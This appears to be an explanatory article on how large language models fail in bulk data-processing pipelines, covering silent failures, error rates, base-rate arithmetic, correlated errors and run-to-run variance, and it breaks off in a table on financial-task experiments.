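# Reliability of large language models in high-volume data processing: how they fail and how failures are measured

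## What these pipelines do and what counts as a failure

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that generates text in response to text. Most people know these models from chatbots, but companies also use them to process data. Software sends the model one document after another with the same instructions and writes the answers into a database, and nobody reads them as they arrive. Snowflake, which sells cloud databases, says in its blog post *Smarter AI Queries* (2026) that some customers run jobs on hundreds of millions of rows a day, with text such as support tickets, product reviews, contracts and survey responses.

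A record is one input to a data-processing job. The pipeline is the software that selects the text, calls the model, parses and checks the answer, and stores it. The model service consists of the machines that run the model, which usually belong to another company, and their software. A loud failure stops the job or raises an error message. A silent failure is a wrong or missing result that raises no error message and passes every automatic check.

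Finance, marketing and e-commerce all have this kind of work. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four models search 15,600 annual reports of US companies for covenants. These are tests in a loan contract, such as a ceiling of 4.00 to 1.00 on the borrower's leverage ratio, and a breach often gives the lender new rights. In marketing, the typical job is to tag customer comments. Google Cloud's *The AI.CLASSIFY function* describes a database command that sorts a table of reviews into Billing, Shipping, Product Quality and Customer Service. By default each review gets exactly one tag, so a comment like "Great product, but the delivery was slow", an example from Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, can be tagged for product quality or shipping but not both. In e-commerce, *Scaling E-Commerce Attribute Extraction with Parallel Decoding* (Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues,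 2026) describes an Amazon pipeline that reads product listings and fills in up to 20 attributes for each.

The running example is a smaller, invented catalogue. A retailer has 1,000,000 products and wants four attributes for each, or 4,000,000 values in total. For coffee makers, the attributes are brew type, pump pressure, grinder type and tank capacity.

### One listing, step by step

Suppose one of the million listings is the espresso machine that Vedula and colleagues use to illustrate their system. The correct answers are "Semi-Automatic", "15 bars", "Conical Burr" and "67 oz".

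The pipeline first selects the text that the model will read. If it cuts long listings at a fixed length and the tank capacity is in the last bullet point, the model never receives the capacity. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes the same mechanism in long conversations and notes that it gives no failure signal, because the model has no access to the missing text. Some cuts are documented. According to Google Cloud's *The ML.GENERATE_TEXT function*, if a video is longer than two minutes, the function returns results for only the first two minutes. A value may also be missing from the text altogether. Human judges of the Amazon pipeline found quantities that appeared only in the product photograph.

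Next, the pipeline pastes the selected text into a prompt template, a fixed set of instructions with a slot for the listing. The template's wording determines what counts as an answer. The prompt in *Breaking the Autoregressive Chain* (Glavas, Vedula and colleagues, 2026) tells the model to write null, the standard marker for an empty value, unless the listing explicitly describes the attribute. Under that rule, the model should write null for the material of a jug sold as "BPA-free". A looser template would let it infer "plastic". When Vedula and colleagues checked values that seemed to lack support in the text, about half were reasonable inferences of this kind.

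The next step is the model call, a request over the network. It can fail because the service is down or the customer has used up a quota. The model may also return a refusal, a reply that declines the task on safety grounds. A hunting knife might trigger one, though an espresso machine is unlikely to. According to Anthropic's documentation, a refusal arrives with status code 200, the web's code for success, and its text may not fit the requested format; a separate field gives the reason. According to Google Cloud's *The AI.GENERATE function*, the result is NULL both when a request fails and when a safety filter blocks the reply. If the retailer's code then writes every empty grinder type as "None", a blocked reply will be recorded as a machine that has no grinder, because "None" is a permitted value with that meaning in the Amazon schema for coffee makers.

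The answer normally comes as JSON, a text format of named fields and values, and a schema lists the fields and their types. Many model services now enforce the schema by constrained decoding, which blocks any continuation that would break the format while the model generates its answer. The values can still be wrong, because "9 bars" and "15 bars" both fit the schema. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, satisfied the schema in 99.3% of cases (weighted by difficulty) but matched only 79.8% of the individual values exactly. The 79.8% is not an upper limit for current systems, because the scoring is strict ("United States" earns nothing where the label is "American") and the tests ran with reasoning switched off where possible.

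A schema can cause a wrong value. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* requires every field to be present and suggests allowing null for optional ones. If a retailer declares pump pressure as plain text without allowing null, the model has to return text even for a drip machine that has no pump. OpenAI also warns that input unrelated to the schema can lead to invented values.

The parser turns the JSON into data. For example, "67 oz" becomes the number 67 and a unit. Anthropic states that a label can come back capitalized differently than in the schema, with no error. If the retailer's list has "Conical burr" and the answer is "Conical Burr", a shopper who filters by "Conical burr" may not see the machine.

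A validator, a fixed rule in code, then accepts or rejects the answer. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) gives a case where the rule was the problem. The pipeline required identifiers to begin with a lower-case letter. A GPT-5.6 model was asked for the identifier of an entity named after a street address and returned 888_7th_avenue, which is faithful to the name but fails the rule. Verma's pipeline tried again with the error message attached, while Amazon's pipeline puts rejected outputs into the next batch. If a pipeline does neither, the record is missing from its results.

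Last, the pipeline writes the results to the database. A sample query in Snowflake's documentation translates customer comments and keeps only the rows whose translation is not empty, so a comment that failed to translate is missing from the result. If the catalogue job used the same filter, 1,300 failed calls would leave 998,700 products, and the job would still report success. For this reason, *Reliable Data Processing with Minimal Toil* (Coucke, Sodt and colleagues, 2021), a Google article about batch jobs (jobs that do a finite amount of work and stop), treats finishing on time and producing correct results as separate targets. It adds that one job's output is often another's input, so corrupt data spreads quickly.

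Gun's covenant pipeline is a rare case in which losses have been broken down by step. Two other language models read the full text of 220 filings for which the pipeline had recorded no covenant level from any of its four original models, and they found a level in 16 of them. In five of the 16, the clause lay outside the selected text, which covered a median of 12% of a document. In eight, the prompt had not asked the models to record that kind of clause as a covenant level. In two, the level was a formula that the pipeline could not convert to a number. In the last, all four models had correctly extracted a minimum ratio of 2:1, but the sentence ran across a page break and the models left the page number and header out of their quotations. A validator that required an exact match with the source therefore rejected all four answers. None of the 16 levels was missed because the models overlooked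 a clause they had been asked for. The sample favours this result because it excludes filings on which the models disagreed, so a clause missed by only one model would not appear in it.

### Filter, map, join and aggregate

Database systems now offer several operations that use a language model, including filling in attributes. *Semantic Operators* (2024) defined these operations collectively as semantic operators, which transform a table according to an instruction in plain language. The paper specifies each operator by a reference procedure, which also determines how many model calls it needs.

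| Operator | Result | Calls by the reference procedure | In the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | The records for which a statement is true | One per record | 1,000,000 to find products "suitable for camping" |
| Map | A new value, or set of values, for every record | One per record | 1,000,000 if one call returns all four attributes |
| Join | The pairs of records, from two tables, that satisfy a statement | Size of one table times size of the other | 20 billion to match against a supplier's list of 20,000 items |
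| Aggregate | One text that condenses many records | One if everything fits in a prompt, otherwise repeated rounds | 10,101 with 100 texts per call |

The last figure comes from summarizing in rounds. The first 10,000 calls reduce the million listings to 10,000 partial summaries, the next 100 reduce those to 100, and one final call combines them. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list a single call for the aggregate in *SEMA* because they leave this splitting to the system. Their counts for the other three operations match the table, and *From Interpretation to Compilation* (2026) gives the same figures for filters, maps and joins in today's systems.

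These call counts are defaults, and a system can reduce them. *SEMA-SQL* (2026) describes joining 7 values with 32, which takes 224 calls with one pair per call but only 5 when the system puts many pairs into each prompt. Amazon's pipeline puts six products into each prompt, which would reduce the catalogue to about 167,000 calls. Google Cloud's classifier has a cheaper mode in which a small local model, trained to imitate the large one, handles most rows. *Semantic Operators* sets statistical accuracy targets for its own shortcuts. These shortcuts also change how failures are distributed. When a prompt contains six products, one answer cut off in the middle can damage the results for several of them.

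### Kinds of error

A setting often determines whether a failed call stops the query or goes unreported. In December 2025, Snowflake's *Error handling for Cortex AI Functions* (2025) described a default under which an error on one row stopped the whole query, and introduced an option to continue. In 2026, Snowflake changed the default so that most of the functions return NULL for a failed row and let the query finish. The new default applies to *AI_FILTER*, Snowflake's semantic filter. In SQL, the standard database language, a condition that evaluates to NULL is neither true nor false, so a product whose call failed appears neither among those "suitable for camping" nor among those that are not. Google Cloud's classifier has a threshold for the share of failed rows that makes a query fail, but the default is 100%, so the classification of the catalogue could lose 999,999 rows and still complete.

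Some failures leave an empty cell, but many silent failures "look like normal completions", according to *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026). In one of its examples, the request is for a compliance report on transactions in the regulated jurisdiction, but the report counts all transactions and gives a total that looks ordinary.

A result is judged right or wrong against a reference label, the answer that the scorer treats as correct, which usually comes from a human reader. Reference labels can themselves be wrong. In an earlier check that Gun cites, two experts judged whether replacement quotations kept the original meaning, and they disagreed on 17 of 100. The error rate is the share of records, or of extracted values, that are wrong against the reference label, and it depends on which unit is counted. If 40,000 products have one wrong attribute each, the catalogue has an error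 rate of 1% by value and 4% by product.

A yes/no property can be recorded wrongly in two ways. Listing a grinder for a machine that doesn't have one is a false positive, and leaving out a grinder that a machine does have is a false negative. Prevalence is the share of records that truly have the property. If 50,000 of the products are coffee makers, their prevalence in the catalogue is 5%.

An invalid output is an answer that the parser or a validator cannot accept, whatever its content. A common form is correct JSON wrapped in Markdown code fences. Verma found 681 such answers from models that had the schema in the prompt but no constrained decoding. Removing the fences made only 48% of them valid. The rest also broke another rule, usually a length limit, that the original error message did not mention. A single percentage of valid outputs does not separate answers that only need their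 fences removed from those that also break other rules.

Run-to-run variance is the variation in outputs when a pipeline processes the same input more than once with the same settings. For example, it might label an espresso machine "Semi-Automatic" on Monday and "Manual" on Tuesday. When Vedula and colleagues ran their pipeline five times on 50 products, about 93% of the outputs were the same or equivalent in meaning, and the rest differed mainly on subjective attributes such as "special features".

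A systematic error pushes results in one direction and does not average out over more records. For example, when Gun's pipeline counted only the main body of each annual report, every model flagged about one filing in five. Adding loan contracts from the attached exhibits raised each model's figure by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Running the narrower version again, or on more filings, would not have corrected this undercount. The error was also shared, meaning that every model in the comparison made it, so their agreement hid it.

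Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the model or the pipeline that alters the error rate. *TRACE* (2026), on another catalogue pipeline, points out that an accuracy figure from a single audit may become less representative as the mix of products changes. This happens, for example, when a retailer measures its errors on kitchen goods and then starts selling car parts. The model can also change. If a user of Google Cloud's classifier doesn't specify a model, the system chooses one for each query, so the same code may call a different model next month.

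### An absent property and a failed search

An empty tank capacity field can mean that the product has no tank or that the seller never stated its size. The pipeline can also leave the field empty because text selection cut off the sentence that gave the capacity, the model call failed, a validator discarded the answer, or the model missed the capacity in the text. In most databases, all six cases look the same.

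Vedula and colleagues distinguish a "correct null", where the attribute is absent, from a "missed extraction", where the value is present but the model returns null. Another language model sorted the outputs for 20,000 products. In the version of the pipeline that Amazon chose, 33.0% of the values were correct nulls and 3.5% were missed extractions, so roughly one null in ten was a failure. This estimate depends on the model's sorting, which agreed with human annotators on 91% of values.

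The distinction also affects how good a pipeline looks on paper. Recall ordinarily means the share of the values really present that the system finds. Glavas and colleagues use a wider version,

recall = (C + CN) / (C + CN + M + I),

where C stands for correct values, CN for correct nulls, M for misses and I for incorrect values. Applied to the Amazon figures, with 52.4% correct values and 1.7% incorrect ones, it gives 94%. Without the correct nulls, recall is 91%. A catalogue full of attributes that sellers rarely state will score well on the wider measure even if the model is poor at finding the few that are there.

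In Gun's study, the selection rules picked out no text in 739 filings. The pipeline recorded these filings as having no covenant level, although no model had processed their text. The label was probably right in nearly every case, but this was known only because full readings of 40 such filings found no covenant.

Some of the ambiguity is easy to remove. Snowflake's functions can return an error message next to each empty value, and Google Cloud's text generator has a status field, so a retailer that stores these can distinguish a failed call from an answer of null. It can also log truncated listings and rejected answers. But no code shows whether a model returned null because it overlooked the tank capacity or because the listing didn't include it. Only checking the listing again can settle that.

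## What probability theory says about errors across many records

If the retailer's pipeline gets 98% of values right, about 80,000 of the catalogue's 4,000,000 values are wrong. This expected count is the number of values times the error rate, whether or not the errors are related.

The number of products with an error does depend on how the errors are related. If each value is wrong independently of the others, all four values of a product are right with probability 0.98⁴, or 92.2%, so about 7.8% of products have at least one error. If errors always affect all four values of a product together, the 80,000 errors fall in 20,000 products, or 2%. The maximum is 8%, when each error falls in a different product, so independence is close to the worst case. A truncated listing tends to lose several attributes at once, which clusters the errors, while a model that confuses two types of grinder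 spreads its errors over many products.

### Rare properties

A small error rate does more damage when the pipeline is looking for something rare. Suppose the retailer wants to review listings that contain a medical claim, and 1% of all listings do. The classifier has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of these listings. Its specificity is also 95%, meaning it leaves 95% of the other listings unflagged.

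| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical claim | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| No medical claim | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flagged listings, or 16%, make a medical claim. The classifier is 95% accurate overall, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

Finding every true case would raise the 16% only to 17%, while cutting the false-positive rate (the share of other listings that the classifier flags) from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a Pinterest system that estimates the share of views going to content that breaks a given policy. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of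 the measured positives false. They therefore tune their prompts to minimize false positives, subject to a limit on missed cases. Most of their false positives are borderline cases, and few are harmless content.

The same arithmetic applies when the reference labels are wrong. Suppose 10% of records have a property, and a classifier detects it with 95% sensitivity and specificity. If the reference labels include every true case but also mark 5% of the other records as positive, and the classifier's errors are independent of the label errors, the classifier's measured sensitivity is only 67%. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) reports simulations of a diagnostic model scored against labels from a language model. Raising the labels' specificity from 90% to 100% reduced the uncertainty in the measured sensitivity by up to 24%, while the same improvement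 in the labels' sensitivity reduced it by at most 6%.

### Acting on the largest values

Companies often sort their data and act on the top of the list, where errors can be concentrated. Suppose 1,000 of the catalogue's 50,000 coffee makers have the wrong tank capacity, an error rate of 2%. In 100 of these, the pipeline lost a decimal point, so that "67.0 oz" became 670. If no real tank holds more than 200 oz and all 100 of these values exceed that, the 100 largest capacities in the database are all wrong.

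Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, tested this with a synthetic set of measurements for 400 materials. They planted errors in 15% of the records, including wrong units, misread digits and values attached to the wrong material. Errors then made up 89% of the twenty largest values. The 89% figure depends on the mix of errors, which they chose to resemble their own database but did not estimate from it. They had built that database by having GPT-4o extract values from scientific papers. They examined 112 of its values, which came from three papers and had passed the pipeline's checks, and 30 were defective. Nine of the 30 were too small by a factor of 10 or 100, so a search for the largest values would miss them.

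Small errors have a similar effect. If a model scores 100 advertising slogans and each score is the slogan's true appeal plus some noise, the winner probably had noise in its favour. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best measured score overstates the true one, on average:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. For 100 slogans, κ is about 2.5. If σ is 10 points and half the variance is noise, the winner scores about 25 points above average, and about 12.5 of those points are noise. With a million slogans, about 24 points would be noise.

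This effect is called the optimizer's curse. The winner can still be the right choice even if its value is overestimated. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, treats the error in the winner's estimated value separately from the loss from picking the wrong option. Scoring the winner again with fresh noise gives a fairer estimate. But if the model scores a certain style of slogan too high, the second score will also be too high, and *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes that picking the maximum also selects for such biases.

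### Measured prevalence and differences between groups

Let θ be the true prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, which is one minus the specificity. The pipeline flags a share s of the records that have the property and a share f of those that don't, so

measured prevalence = sθ + f(1 − θ).

For the medical claims, the measured prevalence is 0.95% + 4.95% = 5.9%, almost six times the true 1%. If the true prevalence were 50%, the measured prevalence would also be 50%, because false positives and false negatives would cancel out. If it were 90%, the measured prevalence would be 86%. Solving the equation for θ gives θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (s − f), which corrects the estimate if human labels provide good values for s and f.

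Now compare two groups. If s and f are the same in both, then

measured difference = (s − f) × true difference.

With 95% sensitivity and specificity, the factor is 0.90, so a true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 9. These errors shrink a difference but cannot reverse it as long as s is larger than f. Gun derives the same shrinkage for a regression that uses the flag to predict something else. If half of the records have the property and a random 5% of the flags are wrong, a true slope of 1 becomes 0.90.

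Errors can distort ratios much more. If 2% of the comments about one brand and 1% of those about another report an injury, the true ratio is 2. The pipeline would measure 6.8% and 5.9%, a ratio of 1.15.

When error rates differ between the groups, the measured difference can have the wrong sign. Suppose 3% of comments about brand A and 1% of comments about brand B report an injury. The sensitivity is 95% for both, but the false-positive rate is 2% for A and 5% for B, perhaps because B's customers joke about "killer coffee". The pipeline measures 4.8% for A and 5.9% for B. If the true rate were 1% for both brands, it would still measure a difference, with 2.9% for A and 5.9% for B.

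Such errors can also exaggerate a real difference. Gun's pipeline showed covenant disclosure rising by about 13 percentage points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 when it counted only the main body of each report, but by less than 8 points when it included the exhibits. Counting only the main body missed more covenants in the early years.

Missing answers also cause bias. If a safety filter blocks half of the comments that report an injury and none of the others, a true injury rate of 3% is measured as about 1.5%, even when every returned label is right. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) finds that language models' accuracy at inferring race or gender from names only partly translates into accurate estimates of gaps between groups. Misclassification could inflate or shrink a gap, and refusals added selection bias, though the analysis of gaps covered only one US state and two outcomes. In social science,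 *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that annotation errors led to missed, exaggerated and reversed effects.

### Why more records do not remove a shared error

Suppose each of N values is wrong with probability p. If the errors are independent, the share of wrong values in a batch has variance p(1 − p)/N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. If any two errors have correlation r, every pair adds a covariance of r × p(1 − p), and the variance becomes

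p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r] / N.

As N grows, this approaches r × p(1 − p) instead of zero. The table shows the standard deviation of a batch's error rate, in percentage points, when p is 2%.

| Number of values | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 40,000 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.007 | 0.44 |

For the whole catalogue, the standard deviation of the error count is about 280 if errors are independent and about 17,700 if the correlation between them is 0.001. With that correlation, 4,000,000 values estimate the underlying error rate no better than 1,000 independent ones would. A correlation of this size arises if the error rate varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of only 0.44 percentage points, which could happen if some months' listings are harder to read than others.

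Averaging over time has the same limit. Dobi and colleagues smooth their daily figures over seven days and warn that correlation between days inflates the variance. If every pair of days has a correlation of 0.5, then under the formula a week of data counts as only 1.75 independent days. Correlation also affects repeated tests. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran each model five times in each of 11 simulated environments. They note that treating the 55 runs as independent would make the uncertainty interval about half as wide as it should be.

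The formula also applies to averaging across models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in different models' outputs. At that correlation, averaging ten models reduces the variance only as much as averaging about three independent models would, and the reduction never exceeds that of four independent models, however many are added.

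A systematic error is worse because it doesn't appear in the variance at all. In the medical claims example, a million listings give a 95% sampling interval of roughly 5.85% to 5.95%, although the true rate is 1%. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, daily changes come less from sampling error than from how the model applies the policy and from shifts in topics. They write that when label quality is the limiting factor, more labels alone do not help, and the remedy is better prompts and targeted human checks.

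### Errors over several steps

Errors can also accumulate within a single record as it moves through the pipeline. If each of k steps fails independently with probability p, and a single failure spoils the result, the chance of success is

(1 − p)^k.

If each step has an independent 1% chance of failing, a five-step chain succeeds 95.1% of the time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. Small improvements per step matter a great deal in long chains. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1% raises that threshold to 693 steps. Wang and colleagues treat this calculation only as a baseline, because real steps are rarely independent and some errors are corrected later.

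Models can complete chains of tasks much more often than they would if errors were independent. Wan and colleagues tested 19 models on tasks that involve calls to simulated web services, first one at a time and then in chains of 20. Multiplying the success rates for single tasks predicted that 41.4% of the chains would succeed, but 74.4% did. These figures exclude two environments in which no model completed the full chain. With those included, GPT-5.5 completed 72.7% of its chains, against a prediction of about 35%.

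Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which checked only the final task and the earlier results that later tasks needed. The other likely reason is that failures cluster, as in the products with four wrong values. A model that gets the early tasks in an environment right tends to get the later ones right too, so more chains finish without a failure than if failures were independent. Of 219 failed runs, 169 had done the work correctly and failed only on the final answer, and 167 of those came from two environments.

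Later checks also help. A run of twenty steps, each with a 1% failure rate, succeeds 82% of the time, but this rises to 98% if a check catches and repairs nine in ten failures. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of permanent failure. Over 100 steps, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure if contaminated runs cannot recover, and about 60% do if contaminated runs have a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

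Repeating a step can catch errors that vary from one attempt to the next. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a 196-step computation of MD5, a standard checksum, in which the system repeated each basic operation and took a vote. With a 1% error rate per step, 196 independent steps would all succeed only 14% of the time. A majority vote among three independent attempts at each step would raise this to 94%, but voting doesn't help when every attempt produces the same error.

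A check is also useless if nothing acts on its result. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents recover.

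Chains do worse than the formula predicts when a step loses information that a later step needs. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) split mathematics problems into stages and compared a pipeline in which each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output with one in which it also received the original problem. On one test, gemma-3-12B's accuracy was 15.0% without the original problem and 55.5% with it, while a single call reached 79.5%. The newer gemma-4-12B lost 37 points in the same way. The study covered models of up to 24 billion parameters, so it does not show how much accuracy larger models lose.

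The loss was greatest when a stage had to condense the problem into a list of quantities. In a three-stage version, the loss fell from 36.5 points to 7 when gemma-3-12B was also asked to keep the relationships between the quantities. A catalogue pipeline that summarizes each listing and then extracts attributes from the summary can lose information in the same way. The summary may be accurate but omit the pump pressure, and the extraction step cannot recover it, even if that step performs well on full listings.

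An error can also make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns and inserted wrong answers into the conversation history. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This held even for large models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3, when they answered without reasoning first. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, and removing earlier turns reduced it in the other models. A pipeline may have this problem if it keeps earlier answers in the same conversation, and starting a new call for each product avoids it.

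Even where errors carry forward, they may explain few of the final mistakes. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) describes a multi-step pipeline that builds a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers. In one branch, the error rate of a later step was 31.4% when the earlier output was clean and 47.5% when it was flawed. But flawed inputs were uncommon and accounted for only 15.7% of the later step's errors, so perfecting the earlier steps would have left most of those errors in place.

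## Running the same job again: experiments on run-to-run variance

Running a pipeline twice on the same records is an easy experiment because it needs no reference labels. If a question has one right answer and the two runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of the next token is. At temperature 1, a token with a probability of 30% is chosen 30% of the time. At temperature 0, the software always chooses the most probable token, so with exact arithmetic the same prompt would always produce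 the same text.

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models use, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, and any result in between has to be rounded up or down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives a result that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again.

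Computing each logit takes an enormous number of such additions. A graphics processor (GPU) splits them into groups and works on the groups in parallel, using small programs called kernels. To keep the GPU busy, a model service processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the kernels group their additions differently depending on the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes varying batch size as the largest source of differences between runs. The batch size depends on how many other requests arrive at that moment, which a customer cannot see or control.

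The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't affect the output, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs on the same question gave different probabilities for the next token. The first gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the second "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature zero, the first run therefore continued with "know" and the second with "have". Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two texts can differ completely after that. If the nearly tied tokens are the beginnings of "Semi-Automatic" and "Manual", the catalogue entry changes.

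Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the noise in the probabilities themselves. They ran test questions 50 times in batches with other questions, using four models and four types of GPU. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely moved, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from the softmax. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

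p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)),

where z₁ and z₂ are the two logits. If the gap between the logits changes by a small amount d, p changes by about p(1 − p)d. With d = 0.125, a probability of 50% moves by about 3 percentage points and a probability of 99% by only about 0.1.

A shift of 0.125 is realistic. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) saw one logit change from 24.625 to 24.5 between runs, which was enough for two tokens to swap places. The prompt was alone in its batch. The variation came from the default routine for one operation on that GPU, and the outputs became identical once they switched the routine off. So varying batches, though the main cause, are not the only cause of differences between runs.

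Fu and colleagues found that noise grew with batch size, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches, so the direction of the effect probably depends on the hardware and software. Either way, the labels that change between runs should mostly be those of borderline cases. A listing with "semi-automatic" in the title will get the same label every time, while one that describes the machine ambiguously may not.

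In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the model Qwen3-30B-A3B at temperature zero on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, varying only the load on the server across three levels. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Qi and colleagues found that 2 of 188 function calls, which resemble the structured answers of a data pipeline, changed with the shape of the batch.

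Some models don't offer temperature zero. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had to run GPT-5-mini at its fixed temperature of 1, where the model by design picks each token partly at random.

### What identical output costs

Batch-invariant kernels add up the numbers for each request in an order that doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a set in September 2025, and the serving programs vLLM and SGLang now have deterministic modes built on them.

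In November 2026, Xin and colleagues measured latency per token in these modes at 1.67 to 10.3 times normal, although the worst cases came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Their own system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the kernel choices that depend on the batch. Its latency was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal.

For an overnight job, throughput (the amount of text processed per hour) matters more than latency. In an offline test with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, Detent kept 95–96% of normal throughput, and the results imply about 83–86% for SGLang's deterministic mode. The loss can be larger when only some requests need deterministic output. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch of 11 needed it, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%.

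Another remedy, from Qi and colleagues, is to keep the ordinary kernels but fix the shape of the batch, which added less than 1% to the latency of ordinary batching in their tests. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32, a 32-bit number format, although it doubles memory use and running time. They compared one model's answers to 500 mathematics problems across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The text diverged on more than 90% of the problems with BF16, but on only 2.2% with FP32.

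These remedies require control of the server, which customers of a commercial model service do not have. The guarantee also ends when the model, hardware or configuration changes.

Identical output isn't always the right goal. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model defines a distribution of possible answers, and that forcing it to give a single one hides its uncertainty. The paper distinguishes three kinds of consistency: bitwise determinism, where every character matches; distributional reproducibility, where the frequencies of different answers stay the same; and semantic stability, where the meaning stays the same. A catalogue mostly needs semantic stability, since "67 oz" and "67 ounces" are the same capacity, but a bank that has to replay a decision for an auditor may need every character to match. Variation is useful in testing because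 a record whose answer changes between runs is probably a close call, which a deterministic mode would hide.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the share of records with the same answer in every run. Pairwise agreement is the share with the same answer in two runs, averaged over all pairs of runs. Suppose a yes/no classifier is perfectly steady on 90% of records and gives either answer with equal probability on the other 10%. The expected values are:

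| Measure | 2 runs | 3 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in every run | 95% | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Pairwise agreement | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The first measure falls as the number of runs grows, so its values are comparable between two studies only if both used the same number of runs. Both measures are also inflated when one answer dominates. If 95% of the answers are "no", two runs that assigned the labels at random in that proportion would agree on 90.5% of records. Kappa statistics correct for this chance agreement. They are 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

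For numerical answers, researchers split the variance into a part between records and a part between repeats of the same record:

reliability = variance between records / (variance between records + variance between repeats).

This ratio depends on the records as well as the model, because the same noise looks larger when the records are more alike.

The retailer can estimate all of these measures by rerunning a random sample instead of the full catalogue. If it reruns 1,000 randomly chosen products and 50 of them change, the 95% confidence interval for the share of products that would change across the whole catalogue is about 3.8% to 6.5%, or 38,000 to 65,000 products.

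### Stable totals, changing records

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 screened the same 1,131 records twice, under nominally identical conditions, to decide which to keep for a literature review.

| | Second run: kept | Second run: not kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run: kept | 454 | 39 | 493 |
| First run: not kept | 55 | 583 | 638 |
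| Total | 509 | 622 | 1,131 |

The share of records kept rose only from 43.6% to 45.0% between the two runs, even though 94 decisions (8.3%) changed, because changes in opposite directions mostly offset each other. Recall was also nearly the same. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, the first run found 261 and the second found 262, but the runs disagreed on 29 of the 316.

Whether this matters depends on how a company uses the results. A monthly count of complaints about broken grinders would stay almost the same, but a customer whose complaint gets attention in only one of the two runs is affected a great deal. A retailer that compares two runs of its catalogue and treats every changed value as a product change will record changes that never happened.

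Keeping every record that either run kept would have raised the number found to 276. The other 40 were missing from both runs.

### Experiments in finance

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models on three financial tasks at two temperatures. They ran each of the 30 conditions 16 times, for a total of 480 runs. They use "output drift" to mean variance between runs, not change over time. The table shows the share of runs with identical text at temperature zero.

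| Model | Questions about annual reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
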